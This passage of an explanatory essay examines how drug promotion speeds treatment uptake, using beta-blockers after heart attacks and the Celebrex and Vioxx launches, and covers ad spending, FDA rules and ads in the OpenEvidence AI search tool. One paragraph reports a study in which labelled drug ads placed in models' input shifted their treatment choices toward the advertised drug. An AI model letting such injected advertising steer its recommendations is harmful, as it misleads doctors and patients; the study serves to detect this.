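# Commercial promotion and unpromoted evidence: how fast treatments, and AI alignment methods, are taken up

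## How drugs are promoted and how uptake is measured

Some prescription drugs reach millions of patients within months of going on sale, while cheap treatments supported by good trials take years to come into wide use. A common explanation is that companies pay to promote new drugs but not old, cheap ones.

Uptake is the share of eligible patients who receive a treatment, tracked over time. Promotion is everything a seller pays for to increase use of its product, including sales visits, free samples, payments to doctors and advertising. A commercial champion is a company that pays to spread a practice because it profits when the practice spreads. Commercial champions could also help explain the uptake of alignment methods, which are techniques meant to make an AI system act as its developers or users intend, or to reveal when it does not. The medical cases come first because medicine has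 decades of trials and sales records to check this explanation against.

### Where the evidence comes from

The standard test of a treatment is the randomised trial. Researchers assign patients by chance to the treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an older drug, and count deaths, heart attacks or some other outcome in each group. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck is due to the treatment. Professional bodies then read the trials and write guidelines that recommend which patients should get which treatments.

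To approve a drug for sale, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires its manufacturer to show that it works, but not that it works better than what doctors already use (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*). Many approvals rest on laboratory measurements or scans that stand in for outcomes like survival. The share of approvals based on at least two pivotal trials (the main trials behind an application) fell from over 80% in 1995–1997 to about 50% in 2015–2017. A new drug can therefore easily have less evidence behind it than the older drug it replaces.

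Companies also spend money before any sales visits, by funding trials of their own products and many professional organisations and guideline committees. Mintzes (2010), in an overview of drug promotion, describes a 2006 guideline on anaemia in kidney disease that raised the target blood level and so widened the use of a hormone treatment. Fourteen of the 16 panel members had funding from companies that made the treatment. Governments or charities usually have to fund new trials or guidelines for old drugs.

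### Counting who gets treated

Insurance claims record each prescription that an insurer paid for, often with the patient's diagnoses, so researchers can follow one person from a hospital stay to the pharmacy. Pharmacy and wholesale sales data cover more of the market, but they count packs or prescriptions and usually don't show why anyone took the drug. Surveys and reviews of medical charts can show why, but their samples are smaller, and people answering surveys misremember or describe their own behavior too favorably.

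The gaps in these records affect promoted and unpromoted drugs differently. Over-the-counter aspirin, cheap generics bought with cash, and free samples leave no insurance claim. Claims can therefore undercount use of the oldest drugs, and of the newest drugs in their first weeks.

The denominator is harder to determine because some patients should not get the drug, so sales alone cannot show whether uptake is high or low. Suppose 1,000 patients with some diagnosis leave hospital and 300 of them have a prescription, an uptake of 30%. If 400 of the 1,000 have another condition that makes the drug unsafe for them, only 600 are eligible and uptake is 50%. If doctors later conclude that half of those 400 could have taken it safely, uptake falls to 37.5%, although the number of prescriptions is the same. Any figure for underuse therefore depends on a medical judgement about eligibility, and doctors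 sometimes disagree about that judgement.

### The channels of promotion

Most promotional money goes on doctors. Detailing, meaning visits by drug company sales representatives to individual prescribers, is the best-known channel, and the representatives also hand out the samples. Schwartz and Woloshin (2019), in *Medical Marketing in the United States, 1997-2016*, assembled spending by channel for 2016:

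| Channel | US spending, 2016 | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Free samples | $13.5 billion | Packs for doctors to give to patients, valued at retail price |
| Consumer advertising | $6.0 billion | 4.6 million ads for named drugs, including 663,000 TV commercials |
| Detailing | $5.6 billion | Office and hospital visits by more than 70,000 representatives |
| Payments to doctors and teaching hospitals | $979 million | Speaking fees, consulting, meals, travel |
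| Disease awareness campaigns | $430 million | Consumer ads about a condition that name no drug |
| Medical journal advertising | $119 million | Ads aimed at doctors |

The samples figure overstates the cost to companies, since a pack costs much less to make than to buy. The payments included $381 million to speakers who present company-developed material over lunch or dinner at company events. Awareness campaigns increase the number of people who think they might need treatment. Companies ran 44 of these campaigns in 1997 and 401 in 2016.

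Other estimates are far higher. Gagnon and Lexchin (2008), as reported by Mintzes, estimated that US promotion cost $57.5 billion in 2004, compared with $31.5 billion for research and development. They attributed 35.5% of the promotional spending, about $20 billion, to sales representatives. A quarter of their total went to activities that the usual market research audits don't cover, including disguised promotion. Because the estimates use different years and data sources, the size of the detailing budget is not known to within a factor of two or three. On any of these estimates, spending on independent information is tiny by comparison. In the UK, which spends more public money on it than many countries do, it came to 0.3% of industry's promotional spending. Mintzes judges that promotion strongly affects prescribing.

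Consumer advertising has grown since 2016, to over $10 billion in 2024 according to Wang and colleagues. The figures for 2025 conflict. Rijo's *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%* (2026) cites the Video Advertising Bureau, a trade group for television companies, which says drug companies spent $6.9 billion on television, down 4%, and $18.7 billion on digital advertising, up 21%. But Fierce Pharma's *2026 forecast* cites data from the ad-tracking firm iSpot showing that television spending, including on over-the-counter brands, rose about 16%. The bureau's digital figure is larger than the 2024 total for all consumer advertising, so the two cannot cover the same categories. Both sources for 2025 put digital spending at around three times spending on the older media.

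### Television rules and ads in AI search tools

Only the United States and New Zealand explicitly allow consumer advertising of prescription drugs. American TV drug ads grew rapidly after 1997, when the FDA let advertisers read out a short statement of the major risks and refer viewers to a website or phone number for the rest, which lawyers call "adequate provision". In September 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would end adequate provision and resume enforcing the existing rules. FDA enforcement letters had dropped from over 130 a year in the late 1990s to three in 2023. Rijo reports that the agency sent 296 letters about promotional material from September 9, 2025 to the end of September 2026. Most concerned drug brands' websites, and 52 named TV ads.

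The change to the television rule is still only a plan, listed in the government's regulatory agenda as a proposal for December 2026. The regulatory affairs society RAPS (2026) points out that the FDA does not always keep to such timetables, and the proposal does not appear to have come out by early December. In *Coming Soon*, Levy and Wasserstein (2026) expect the rule to amount to a ban on these commercials, because reading out a full risk summary would make them too long to afford. According to EMARKETER's *Trump agenda pushes for full safety disclosures in drug ads* (2026), it is unclear whether the rule would cover digital ads. If it does not, the rule would not apply to most of the money already spent on advertising.

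Advertisers can now also reach doctors as they look up a treatment. OpenEvidence is an AI search tool that summarises medical research, free to verified US physicians and funded by advertising. The Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, reports that more than half of US physicians use it regularly, although a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians put the share at 45%. Users see ads, many of them from drug companies, during the five seconds or so before an answer appears. The company says this happens on 5% of questions. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary, describes a study of 271 million questions in which about a third concerned treatment and 14% concerned diagnosis; three of the study's authors work for the company. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the company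 offered to integrate the tool with every US hospital's electronic health records for free.

OpenEvidence's ad revenue is small so far, at about $150 million a year according to EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence doubles in value as AI heats up physicians' medical search*. That is under 1% of what drug companies spent on marketing to professionals in 2016. Critics worry about where the ads appear. Medical journal editors have a rule against selling ads to run beside articles on the same product, and EBSCO, which sells a competing tool, complains in *Are physicians easy prey?* that some AI tools now do this.

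Some evidence suggests that drug ads can also influence an AI model when they appear in its input. Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues gave 12 models 33 physician-written cases, with or without a real, clearly labelled drug ad placed just before the case. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the models went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it. The models often switched between clinically acceptable drugs, so a check for medical errors could easily miss the ad's effect. The result does not apply directly to OpenEvidence, because the experiment put the ad into the model's input, whereas OpenEvidence shows it to doctors while they wait. The researchers also did not measure any effect on prescriptions.

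### Patents and generics

Most promotion concerns relatively new, patented drugs, and Mintzes gives two reasons for this. A patent gives one company the sole right to sell a drug for a limited time, so the company that pays for promotion gets all the extra prescriptions it brings in. The drug also sells at a high price during that time.

After a drug's loss of exclusivity, other companies may sell copies, called generics. Several makers then usually offer the same drug at a low price, and in the US a pharmacist can generally fill a prescription with whichever maker's version is in stock. If five makers share the market equally and one hires salespeople to promote the drug to doctors, about four-fifths of any new sales go to its rivals. So generic makers mostly compete on price rather than by promoting to doctors.

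Schwartz and Woloshin found that consumer advertising grew for nearly every class of drug between 1997 and 2016. But it fell from $307 million to $35 million for allergy drugs, and from $138 million to $48 million for cholesterol drugs. Spending fell because the big sellers, which worked as well as before, had lost their patents or moved to over-the-counter sale, and no equally large campaigns replaced theirs.

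A company can also promote a new drug that is very similar to its old one. Esomeprazole (Nexium), a drug for stomach acid, is almost identical to omeprazole, which was already off patent and much cheaper. Sales of esomeprazole still reached $7.8 billion in 2008, the third highest of any drug in the world.

### The claim and four rival explanations

The claim to test is that, when two treatments have equally good evidence, commercial promotion makes the promoted one reach eligible patients sooner. Finding that an unpromoted treatment spread slowly does not establish this, because at least four other factors could have slowed it.

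- The practice is hard to carry out. A new pill takes one line on a prescription pad, whereas a treatment that needs repeated dose changes or a retrained team takes longer whoever profits. If this is the obstacle, simple unpromoted treatments should spread quickly.
- Doctors fear harm. They may have learned in training that the drug is dangerous for certain patients, and a death they caused weighs more on them than one they failed to prevent. Uptake should then be lowest among the patients who look most fragile.
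- The evidence is disputed. Trials may be small, or conflict, or leave out the kind of patient the doctor actually sees. Waiting is reasonable in that case, and use should jump once a decisive trial comes out.
- Insurers and hospitals stand in the way. This can stop a drug with a company behind it too. Some insurers refused to pay for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its approval in 2021, as Wang and colleagues recount, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2024.

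These factors can all operate at once, and promotion can affect uptake by changing them. For example, a sales representative may ease a doctor's fears or help with the insurer's paperwork.

Comparing how fast promoted and unpromoted drugs spread overstates the effect of promotion, because companies promote the drugs they expect to sell, such as easy-to-take drugs for common conditions. Many of those would have spread quickly without any salespeople. Representatives also tend to call on doctors who already prescribe heavily, and campaigns cluster around a drug's launch, when interest is high anyway.

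The bias can also run in the other direction. Consumer advertising takes a larger share of the marketing budget for drugs with limited therapeutic benefit than for drugs with greater benefit, according to research cited by Wang and colleagues. If companies most heavily promote the drugs that doctors would otherwise be reluctant to prescribe, a simple comparison understates the effect of promotion. Without knowing which bias is larger, it is hard to tell whether the raw comparison is too high or too low.

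To separate the effect of promotion from the effect of a drug's own prospects, researchers can look for cases where something else changes the amount of promotion. Sometimes they can randomise it themselves. In a 2005 trial that Schwartz and Woloshin describe, actors posing as patients visited primary care doctors and were randomly assigned to mention an ad for the antidepressant Paxil or make no request. Among actors with the symptoms of major depression, 53% of those who mentioned the ad were prescribed an antidepressant, against 31% of those who made no request. For adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to stress, the figures were 55% and 10%. Mentioning the ad therefore reduced undertreatment of depression but also increased overtreatment of adjustment disorder.

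Trials like that are rare, and researchers more often study an outside event that reduces promotion, such as a hospital banning sales visits or a patent expiring on a date fixed years before. Neither event changes the drug itself, but the price drops soon after a patent expires, and in that case researchers have to separate the effect of the lower price from the effect of the lost promotion.

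## Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure by blocking the effects of adrenaline. In a heart attack (myocardial infarction), part of the heart muscle dies for lack of blood and later turns to scar. Survivors run a high risk of a second attack, and the scar can set off a rhythm disturbance that kills within minutes. In 1981 and 1982 two large trials found that beta-blockers prevented some of these deaths. Yet around 1990 most elderly American survivors who could have taken a beta-blocker were not getting one. The case became a standard example of a cheap, proven treatment that supposedly spread slowly because no company was promoting it.

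### The trials of 1981 and 1982

The Norwegian trial, published in 1981, tested the beta-blocker timolol. Its investigators evaluated 3,647 patients aged 20 to 75 and excluded almost half, including 18% for whom a beta-blocker looked unsafe and 9% who already needed one for another reason. They randomised the other 1,884 to timolol or a placebo between one and four weeks after the heart attack. During up to 33 months of follow-up, 98 of the 945 patients on timolol died (10%), against 152 of the 939 on placebo (16%). *Does timolol reduce mortality and reinfarction in patients ages 65-75 years*, an analysis of the 732 participants in that age range, also found significantly fewer deaths and repeat heart attacks on timolol.

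The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, published in 1982, was twice the size. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a government body, paid for it. According to *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* (1993), a later analysis of its data, 31 centres in the United States and Canada enrolled patients from 1978 to 1980. The 3,837 participants started on propranolol, the oldest widely used beta-blocker, or a placebo within three weeks of their heart attack. The institute stopped the trial nine months early because the difference in deaths was already clear. NHLBI's *The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (BHAT)* reports that 7.2% of the propranolol group died over an average of about two years, compared with 9.8% of the placebo group.

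That is a 26% lower death rate, or one death prevented for about every 38 people treated for two years. Half of the difference was in sudden cardiac deaths, which fell from 4.6% to 3.3%. Tiredness, low blood pressure, cold hands and feet and narrowing of the airways were more common on propranolol, but serious side effects were rare. The investigators recommended the drug for at least three years in patients who could safely take it.

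Neither trial enrolled anyone over 75. The American participants had a mean age of 54.8, only 16% were women, and the investigators excluded people with a history of severe heart failure or adult asthma, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Beta Blocker Heart Attack Trial* (2010). Doctors also had a recent reason to be wary of beta-blockers. A 1975 trial of an earlier one, practolol, had found fewer deaths among 3,038 heart attack survivors, but the investigators had to end it early because the drug caused severe reactions in the eyes, the skin and the lining of the abdomen. By 1982, three beta-blockers, including practolol, had reduced deaths in trials.

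### Underuse in New Jersey, 1987 to 1991

Soumerai, Goldman and colleagues provided the best-known evidence of underuse in *Adverse Outcomes of Underuse of β-Blockers in Elderly Survivors* (1997). They linked New Jersey Medicare hospital records to drug claims from 1987 to 1992 and found 5,332 people aged 65 or over who had prescription coverage and had survived at least 30 days after a heart attack. They judged 3,737 of them eligible for a beta-blocker.

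Only 21% of the eligible patients received a beta-blocker in the 90 days after leaving hospital, and that share did not change between 1987 and 1991. Patients were almost three times as likely to get a new prescription for a calcium channel blocker as for a beta-blocker. Calcium channel blockers were a newer class of heart and blood pressure drug with no comparable record of saving lives after a heart attack. Older patients and those taking a calcium channel blocker were less likely to receive a beta-blocker.

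Over two years, the death rate among people who received a beta-blocker was 43% lower than among those who did not, after adjustment for age, illness and social background (95% confidence interval 31% to 53%). The reduction was substantial even in people over 85. Recipients also returned to hospital for heart problems 22% less often.

Patients who took a calcium channel blocker instead of a beta-blocker had about twice the risk of death. Soumerai and colleagues thought these patients did worse because they went without a beta-blocker, and did not conclude that calcium channel blockers were themselves harmful. AHCPR (1997), the federal health research agency that funded the study, left that explanation out of its press advisory and announced that patients given the newer drugs had doubled their risk of death.

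### Why 43% is probably too high

Doctors chose which of the New Jersey patients got a beta-blocker; treatment was not randomised. Doctors tend not to prescribe the drug to people who look frail, have weak hearts or bad lungs, or seem unlikely to live long, and those people die sooner whatever they take. A researcher can adjust for illnesses that appear in the records, but claims data include little about how breathless someone is or how much heart muscle they lost. Timing could have added to the bias, because a person who died in the second month after discharge had less time to fill a prescription and so was more likely to be counted as untreated.

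A much larger study shows how much adjustment can matter. Krumholz and colleagues reviewed the medical charts of 115,015 Medicare-age heart attack patients across the United States in 1998, and Huffman (1999) summarised the results in *Efficacy of Beta Blockers in Elderly Patients with MI*. Half of the 45,308 good candidates for a beta-blocker received one. In the year after discharge, 7.7% of the treated patients died, against 12.6% of the untreated. The death rate was therefore 39% lower among treated patients, close to the New Jersey figure, but the gap shrank to 14% once the researchers adjusted for everything they had extracted from the charts.

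The lower figure is more believable because charts hold more clinical detail than claims, but it could still be too high or too low. Given the 12.6% death rate among untreated patients, a 43% reduction would save one life for about every 18 people treated, and a 14% reduction would save one for about every 57.

The same doubt applies to a result that did much to change doctors' minds about who could take these drugs. Stephen Gottlieb of the University of Maryland studied heart attack patients whom doctors generally considered poor candidates for beta-blockers because of old age, lung disease, diabetes or low blood pressure. *Beta blockers*, a short summary of the work, reports a 40% lower death rate among those who went home with the drug. But only 34% of the sample did, and doctors have the most reason to pick the healthiest for treatment among patients like these.

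Beta-blockers reduced deaths by about a quarter in the American randomised trial and a third in the Norwegian one. Even if the reduction was only 14%, a 21% treatment rate left many avoidable deaths. The size of the New Jersey estimate is open to doubt, but the finding of underuse doesn't depend on it.

### Was promotion the reason?

Soumerai and colleagues wrote only that marketing of calcium channel blockers "may have also contributed" to the low rate. They listed doctors' fears about side effects as another possible cause, and reported that most cardiologists already believed beta-blockers saved lives. A sales representative with copies of the trials would therefore have had little new to tell cardiologists, at least.

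A bigger problem for the promotion explanation is that companies had a financial interest in promoting beta-blockers when the evidence came out. Ayerst sold propranolol in the United States as Inderal, and Merck sold timolol as Blocadren. Generic propranolol reached American pharmacies around 1985, so Ayerst had about three years after the trial to profit from the result. But atenolol kept its American patent until about 1991, and generic metoprolol arrived only around the end of 1993. Both drugs had also been tested in heart attack patients, metoprolol in Gothenburg in 1983 and atenolol in a 1986 trial with more than 16,000 participants. So for nearly all of the New Jersey study, companies were selling patented beta-blockers supported by trials in heart attack patients, yet the treatment rate stayed at 21%.

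Advertising from the period confirms that companies were paying to promote the class. Wang, Ausiello and Stafford (1999), in *Trends in antihypertensive drug advertising, 1985-1996*, went through 210 issues of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and worked out what share of the advertising pages went to each class of blood pressure drug:

| Drug class | Share of ad pages, 1985 | Share of ad pages, 1996 |
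|---|---|---|
| Beta-blockers | 12.4% | 0% |
| Calcium channel blockers | 4.6% | 26.9% |
| Thiazide-type and other diuretics | 4.2% | 0% |
| ACE inhibitors (a newer class) | 3.5% | 4.3% |

In 1985 beta-blockers took up slightly more advertising space than the other three drug classes combined. In 1996 they had none, while calcium channel blockers filled more than a quarter of the pages. Wang, Ausiello and Stafford suggest that this could explain why calcium channel blockers displaced older blood pressure drugs that had better evidence.

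The timing of this advertising fits poorly with the use of beta-blockers after heart attacks. Elderly survivors rarely received beta-blockers in the late 1980s, soon after the class had dominated the advertising, and received them much more often in the mid-1990s, when the class had vanished from it. If advertising had controlled use after heart attacks, use should have fallen.

The page counts are only a rough guide to promotion, because journal ads were a small part of companies' promotional spending and the counts cover only one journal. They also don't separate ads about heart attacks from ads about blood pressure, which was a far larger market. Companies may well have promoted beta-blockers hard while barely mentioning heart attack survivors.

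Promotion of calcium channel blockers could have reduced beta-blocker use, even while beta-blockers were also being promoted. This version of the promotion explanation holds up better. Many heart attack survivors also have angina (chest pain from narrowed arteries) or high blood pressure, and both classes of drug treat both conditions. A doctor already persuaded to use a calcium channel blocker had less reason to add a beta-blocker, and some combinations of the two can slow the heart dangerously. In New Jersey and in the national chart review, patients taking calcium channel blockers were less likely to get a beta-blocker.

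But the same pattern would appear if doctors were already nervous about beta-blockers and prescribed calcium channel blockers instead. None of these studies can show which explanation is right. Beta-blocker use also rose in the 1990s despite heavy advertising of calcium channel blockers.

There is more direct support for fear of harm as an explanation. *Changes in rates of β-blocker use between 1994 and 1997* (2000), a study of older people in Pennsylvania, found that untreated survivors tended to be sicker and were more likely to have heart failure, asthma or chronic lung disease. In New Jersey, too, patients who had heart failure or were over 75 were less likely to receive beta-blockers. Some of that fear was reasonable, since the original trials had excluded these patients.

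It can't account for all of the undertreatment, because Krumholz and colleagues excluded people with asthma, chronic lung disease, heart failure, low blood pressure or a very slow heartbeat before counting candidates, and half of the remaining patients still went without beta-blockers. The type of doctor also mattered. In Pennsylvania, the odds of treatment were about 50% higher for patients with at least one prescription from a cardiologist, and in the national review family physicians prescribed beta-blockers less often than cardiologists and internists did. Some doctors outside cardiology may not have followed the heart attack trials or may have remembered only the old warnings.

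Cost seems to have been a minor factor, because everyone in the New Jersey and Pennsylvania studies had drug coverage. The treatment was a pill, although doctors had to adjust the dose. The main causes seem most likely to have been old fears about beta-blockers and slower change in practice outside cardiology. Promotion of competing drugs may have made both worse.

### How use became nearly universal

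The Pennsylvania study followed 9,534 survivors aged 65 or over in a state drug assistance programme. Beta-blocker use rose from 39.6% in 1994 to 58.6% in 1997. These are percentages of all survivors, including those with asthma or other reasons to avoid the drug, so they understate uptake compared with the New Jersey figure.

In 1996 the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a non-profit that rates American health plans, began publicly reporting how many heart attack patients in each plan received a beta-blocker prescription within seven days of leaving hospital. The federal agency that ran Medicare also used NCQA's measures to judge the private plans it paid. This kind of pressure on health plans can exist without a company that profits from the drug.

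NCQA soon extended the national measure to people over 75, an age group that the trials had excluded. According to AHCPR, the Medicare agency asked for the change after seeing preliminary results from the New Jersey study, which was observational, and NCQA relied on that study.

When NCQA first reported the measure, about two-thirds of patients received the drug. MDedge's *β-Blocker Quality Measure Focuses on Outpatients* reports that by 2006 the figure was 98% in private plans, 94% in Medicare managed care and 88% in managed care under Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. NCQA's committee voted unanimously to retire the measure on May 8, 2007. Thomas Lee, who co-chaired the committee, wrote a "eulogy" for it in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He opened by saying the measure was "simply no longer needed", as quoted in the hospital blog post *Three for the Road*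 (2007).

Hospitals had a similar measure. From 2002 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, required them to report on heart attack care or other core areas. It published the data from 2004, when Medicare began to penalise hospitals that did not report. *Accountability Measures* (Chassin, Loeb and colleagues, 2010) reports that the share of eligible patients who received a beta-blocker at discharge rose from 87.3% in 2002 to 98.3% in 2009. In 2002 about half of hospitals gave the drug to more than 90% of eligible patients, and by 2009 nearly all of them did. The National Quality Forum, which endorses quality measures, endorsed the hospital measure in 2007 and moved it to "reserve status" five years later because beta-blocker use was so widespread, according to its *Good Measures Improve Clinical Care*.

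Chassin and colleagues point out that nearly every American hospital took part, so there is no comparison group to show how much of this improvement would have happened without the measures. Hospitals were already at 87% before the public could see any scores. Guidelines had recommended beta-blockers for years, and new doctors were coming from training in which prescribing them after a heart attack was routine.

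Commercial promotion also returned. Carvedilol, a newer beta-blocker still under patent, gained American approval for heart failure in 1997, and a trial published in 2001 found that it helped heart attack survivors with weakened hearts. Its sales campaign may have made doctors more comfortable with the whole class. The later rise in use shows that a mostly off-patent class of drugs could reach nearly everyone, but this happened alongside some promotion.

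The 98% figure also counts prescriptions written or filled soon after discharge. Only 68% to 72% of patients, depending on the type of insurance, were still taking a beta-blocker six months later. James Dove, then president of the American College of Cardiology, told MDedge that patients stop because of cost, forgetfulness or fear of side effects, or because they feel better. NCQA replaced the retired measure with one that tracks whether patients stay on the drug for six months.

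### What the newer trials found

While beta-blocker use was rising, the treatment of heart attacks changed. Hospitals now usually reopen the blocked artery within hours, using a balloon and a small metal tube (a stent), which saves heart muscle that would once have died. Patients also go home on cholesterol-lowering statins and stronger anti-clotting drugs. Borja Ibáñez, who led one of the new trials, said in the American College of Cardiology's *Beta-Blocker Therapy Following MI the Focus of Late-Breaking Research at ESC Congress* (2025) that the evidence for beta-blockers predates these treatments and needed to be re-examined.

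The new trials sort patients by ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pumps out with each beat. Cardiologists call 50% or more preserved, 40% to 49% mildly reduced and under 40% reduced. People in the lowest group have usually lost the most muscle. Doctors still regard beta-blockers as essential for this group and for anyone with heart failure, so the new trials did not enrol these patients.

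Each trial randomised patients to a beta-blocker or none within two weeks of a heart attack. In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 means fewer events with the drug, and a 95% confidence interval that includes 1 means the difference could be due to chance.

| Trial | Ejection fraction | Main outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPITAL-RCT (2018), Japan | 40% or more | Death, heart attack, heart failure or other acute coronary event | 0.75 (0.47–1.16) |
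| REDUCE-AMI (2024), mainly Sweden | 50% or more | Death or heart attack | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) |
| REBOOT (2025), Spain and Italy | 40% or more | Death, heart attack or heart failure | 1.04 (0.89–1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK (2025), Norway and Denmark | 40% or more | Death or major cardiovascular event | 0.85 (0.75–0.98) |

REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK came out together in August 2025, and their results seemed to conflict. The trials measured different outcomes, and both mixed people with preserved and mildly reduced heart function. The drugs may also have differed. NEJM Journal Watch notes that 95% of treated patients in BETAMI-DANBLOCK took long-acting metoprolol, whereas doctors across all the trials used bisoprolol slightly more often.

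The investigators then pooled the individual patient records, which let them use the same outcome for everyone and analyze patients separately by heart function. In patients with mildly reduced function, beta-blockers cut the combined rate of death, heart attack and heart failure by 25% (hazard ratio 0.75, confidence interval 0.58 to 0.97). The interval is wide because most participants had preserved function, but it points to a real benefit.

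In patients with preserved function, by contrast, beta-blockers showed no clear benefit. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues, 2025) pooled 17,801 patients from the trials in the table, with a median follow-up of 3.6 years. One of the three events occurred in 8.1% of those assigned to a beta-blocker and 8.3% of those assigned to none (hazard ratio 0.97, interval 0.87 to 1.07). There were 335 deaths in the beta-blocker group and 326 in the other. The interval for deaths, from an 11% reduction to a 21% increase, rules out a reduction close to the 26% found in 1982 for these patients.

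A smaller benefit is still possible. Heart attacks were 11% less common with the drug, and events in the first year were 12% less common, though both differences could be due to chance. Patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug, and 11% to 18% of participants switched groups within the first year, which would tend to hide a real effect. Kristensen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't cover everyone with a preserved ejection fraction. In BETAMI and DANBLOCK, about half the people screened were ineligible despite adequate heart function, mostly because they needed a beta-blocker for another condition, such as an irregular heartbeat or uncontrolled blood pressure.

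Two further trials tested whether people already on the drug could stop. In ABYSS, which NEJM Journal Watch (2024) summarised, 3,698 French patients with an ejection fraction of at least 40% either stayed on a beta-blocker or stopped. On its main outcome, which included hospital admissions for heart and circulation problems, ABYSS did not show that stopping was as safe as continuing. But it found no effect on death, heart attack, heart failure and stroke combined.

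A Korean trial, SMART-DECISION, gave a more reassuring result. *Discontinuation of Beta-Blocker Therapy after Myocardial Infarction* (2026) reports on 2,540 stable patients with an ejection fraction of at least 40% who had taken a beta-blocker for a year or more. After four years, an estimated 7.2% of those who stopped and 9.0% of those who continued had died, had another heart attack or been admitted to hospital with heart failure. The trial was designed to detect only a fairly large harm. Stopping would be judged acceptable if the data ruled out a 40% increase in risk, and the upper limit was a 13% increase, well below that threshold.

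### A practice that outlived its conditions

The old and new results can both be right. Roughly 4.7% of patients died each year in the placebo group of the 1982 trial, compared with about 1% in the untreated group of the 2025 pooled analysis. Some of that gap exists because the 2025 analysis left out everyone with a weakened heart, but much of it comes from better treatment. Half of the deaths that propranolol prevented were sudden, of the kind that scarred heart muscle can cause. Patients whose arteries are reopened quickly have less scarring, so a beta-blocker has fewer of these deaths to prevent.

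The New Jersey patients had their heart attacks between those two periods, when few elderly people had their arteries reopened, so the old trials were a better guide to their care than the new ones would be. Their treatment rate still seems too low. The right rate is harder to determine for 2007, when NCQA retired its first measure with 98% of privately insured patients on the drug. Reopening arteries was common by then, and some of those patients had preserved heart function and probably gained little, but nobody had run a large trial to find out. If eligibility should have depended on heart function, the measure's denominator included patients it should have left out, and some of them were treated unnecessarily.

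Promotion explains little here, since most beta-blockers had long been cheap generics. But the lack of a commercial sponsor may have delayed the retesting. A company has little reason to pay for a trial that could show patients don't need a generic drug, or that they can stop taking it. Most of the money for the trials in the pooled analysis came from public research bodies, regional hospital authorities and foundations, and South Korea's health ministry funded SMART-DECISION. REDUCE-AMI was the first large retest to report results, 42 years after the American trial.

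Guidelines have also been slow to change. European guidelines from 2023 give beta-blockers a weaker recommendation for patients without reduced heart function. The American guideline of 2025, written after REDUCE-AMI but before REBOOT, gives them its strongest recommendation for all heart attack patients, regardless of ejection fraction. *Management of Acute Coronary Syndrome* (March 2026), a synopsis for general doctors, still summarises that guideline. Cardiologists at the European congress in August 2026 debated whether to stop using the drugs in patients with preserved function, and the programme for ESC's *No more beta-blockers for post-myocardial infarction patients* (2026) lists the case in favour.

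The six-month quality measure also remains in use. Arizona Care Network's tip sheet for doctors, *Persistence of Beta-Blocker Treatment After a Heart Attack* (2026), defines success as 180 days of treatment for adults after a heart attack, with exceptions for frail older people and those who can't safely take the drug. NCQA's *WHAT IS PUBLIC COMMENT?* does not list it among the measures proposed for retirement for 2027. A health plan can therefore still raise its score by keeping patients with preserved heart function on a drug that, for most of them, no longer appears to prevent deaths.

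## Celebrex and Vioxx: rapid uptake of promoted painkillers

In 1999, large companies began selling two new painkillers in the United States: Pfizer and Searle sold celecoxib as Celebrex, and Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx. That year, doctors chose one of the two at 35% of the visits where they prescribed an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Beta-blockers, by contrast, reached only 21% of eligible heart attack survivors in New Jersey almost a decade after the main trials.

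### What the drugs were meant to do

Older anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, naproxen and diclofenac block two related enzymes. COX-2 triggers inflammation, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining. Blocking both relieves pain but can cause ulcers, especially in people who take high doses for a long time, and some ulcers bleed badly enough to kill. Celecoxib and rofecoxib are COX-2 inhibitors, which have little effect on COX-1, so in theory they should relieve pain with less bleeding.

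When the drugs were launched, there was evidence that they caused fewer ulcers than the older drugs and relieved pain equally well. Much less was known about serious bleeding, which many ulcers never cause. Dowden (2003), in *Coax, COX and cola*, points out that the major trials, CLASS for celecoxib and VIGOR for rofecoxib, were not published until late 2000. Until then, most of what Australian doctors knew about the drugs came directly or indirectly from the manufacturers.

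Both trials, as published, favoured the new drugs. But the CLASS paper covered only the first six months. The FDA had 12 months of data, which suggested that celecoxib caused about as many ulcer complications as diclofenac and ibuprofen. Simon McErlane, Pfizer Australia's medical director, disputed this reading in *Are new drugs as good as they claim to be*, an exchange with Lexchin. He argued that CLASS had less than a 50% chance of detecting a real difference and that larger datasets had shown one. Later celecoxib trials mostly support him on bleeding.

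The new drugs also cost 10 to 15 times as much as the drugs they replaced, according to UChicago Medicine's *Study shows drugs such as Vioxx and Celebrex were widely over-used* (2005). In Australia they cost about twice as much.

### How fast use grew

In 1999, American pharmacies filled 16.6 million prescriptions for Celebrex, which launched in January, and 4.6 million for Vioxx, which the FDA approved in May. These figures come from *COX-2 inhibitors top 20 mil. scripts*, a report in the drug industry newsletter Pink Sheet.

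Celecoxib went on sale in Australia in 1999 too, but the government did not add it to the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme, the national list of subsidised drugs, until August 1, 2000. *Going against the flow* (Grocott and Metcalfe, 2005) reports that doctors wrote 800,000 prescriptions in the next 30 days. By the end of December, the total had passed 1.5 million and the government had spent more than A$76 million.

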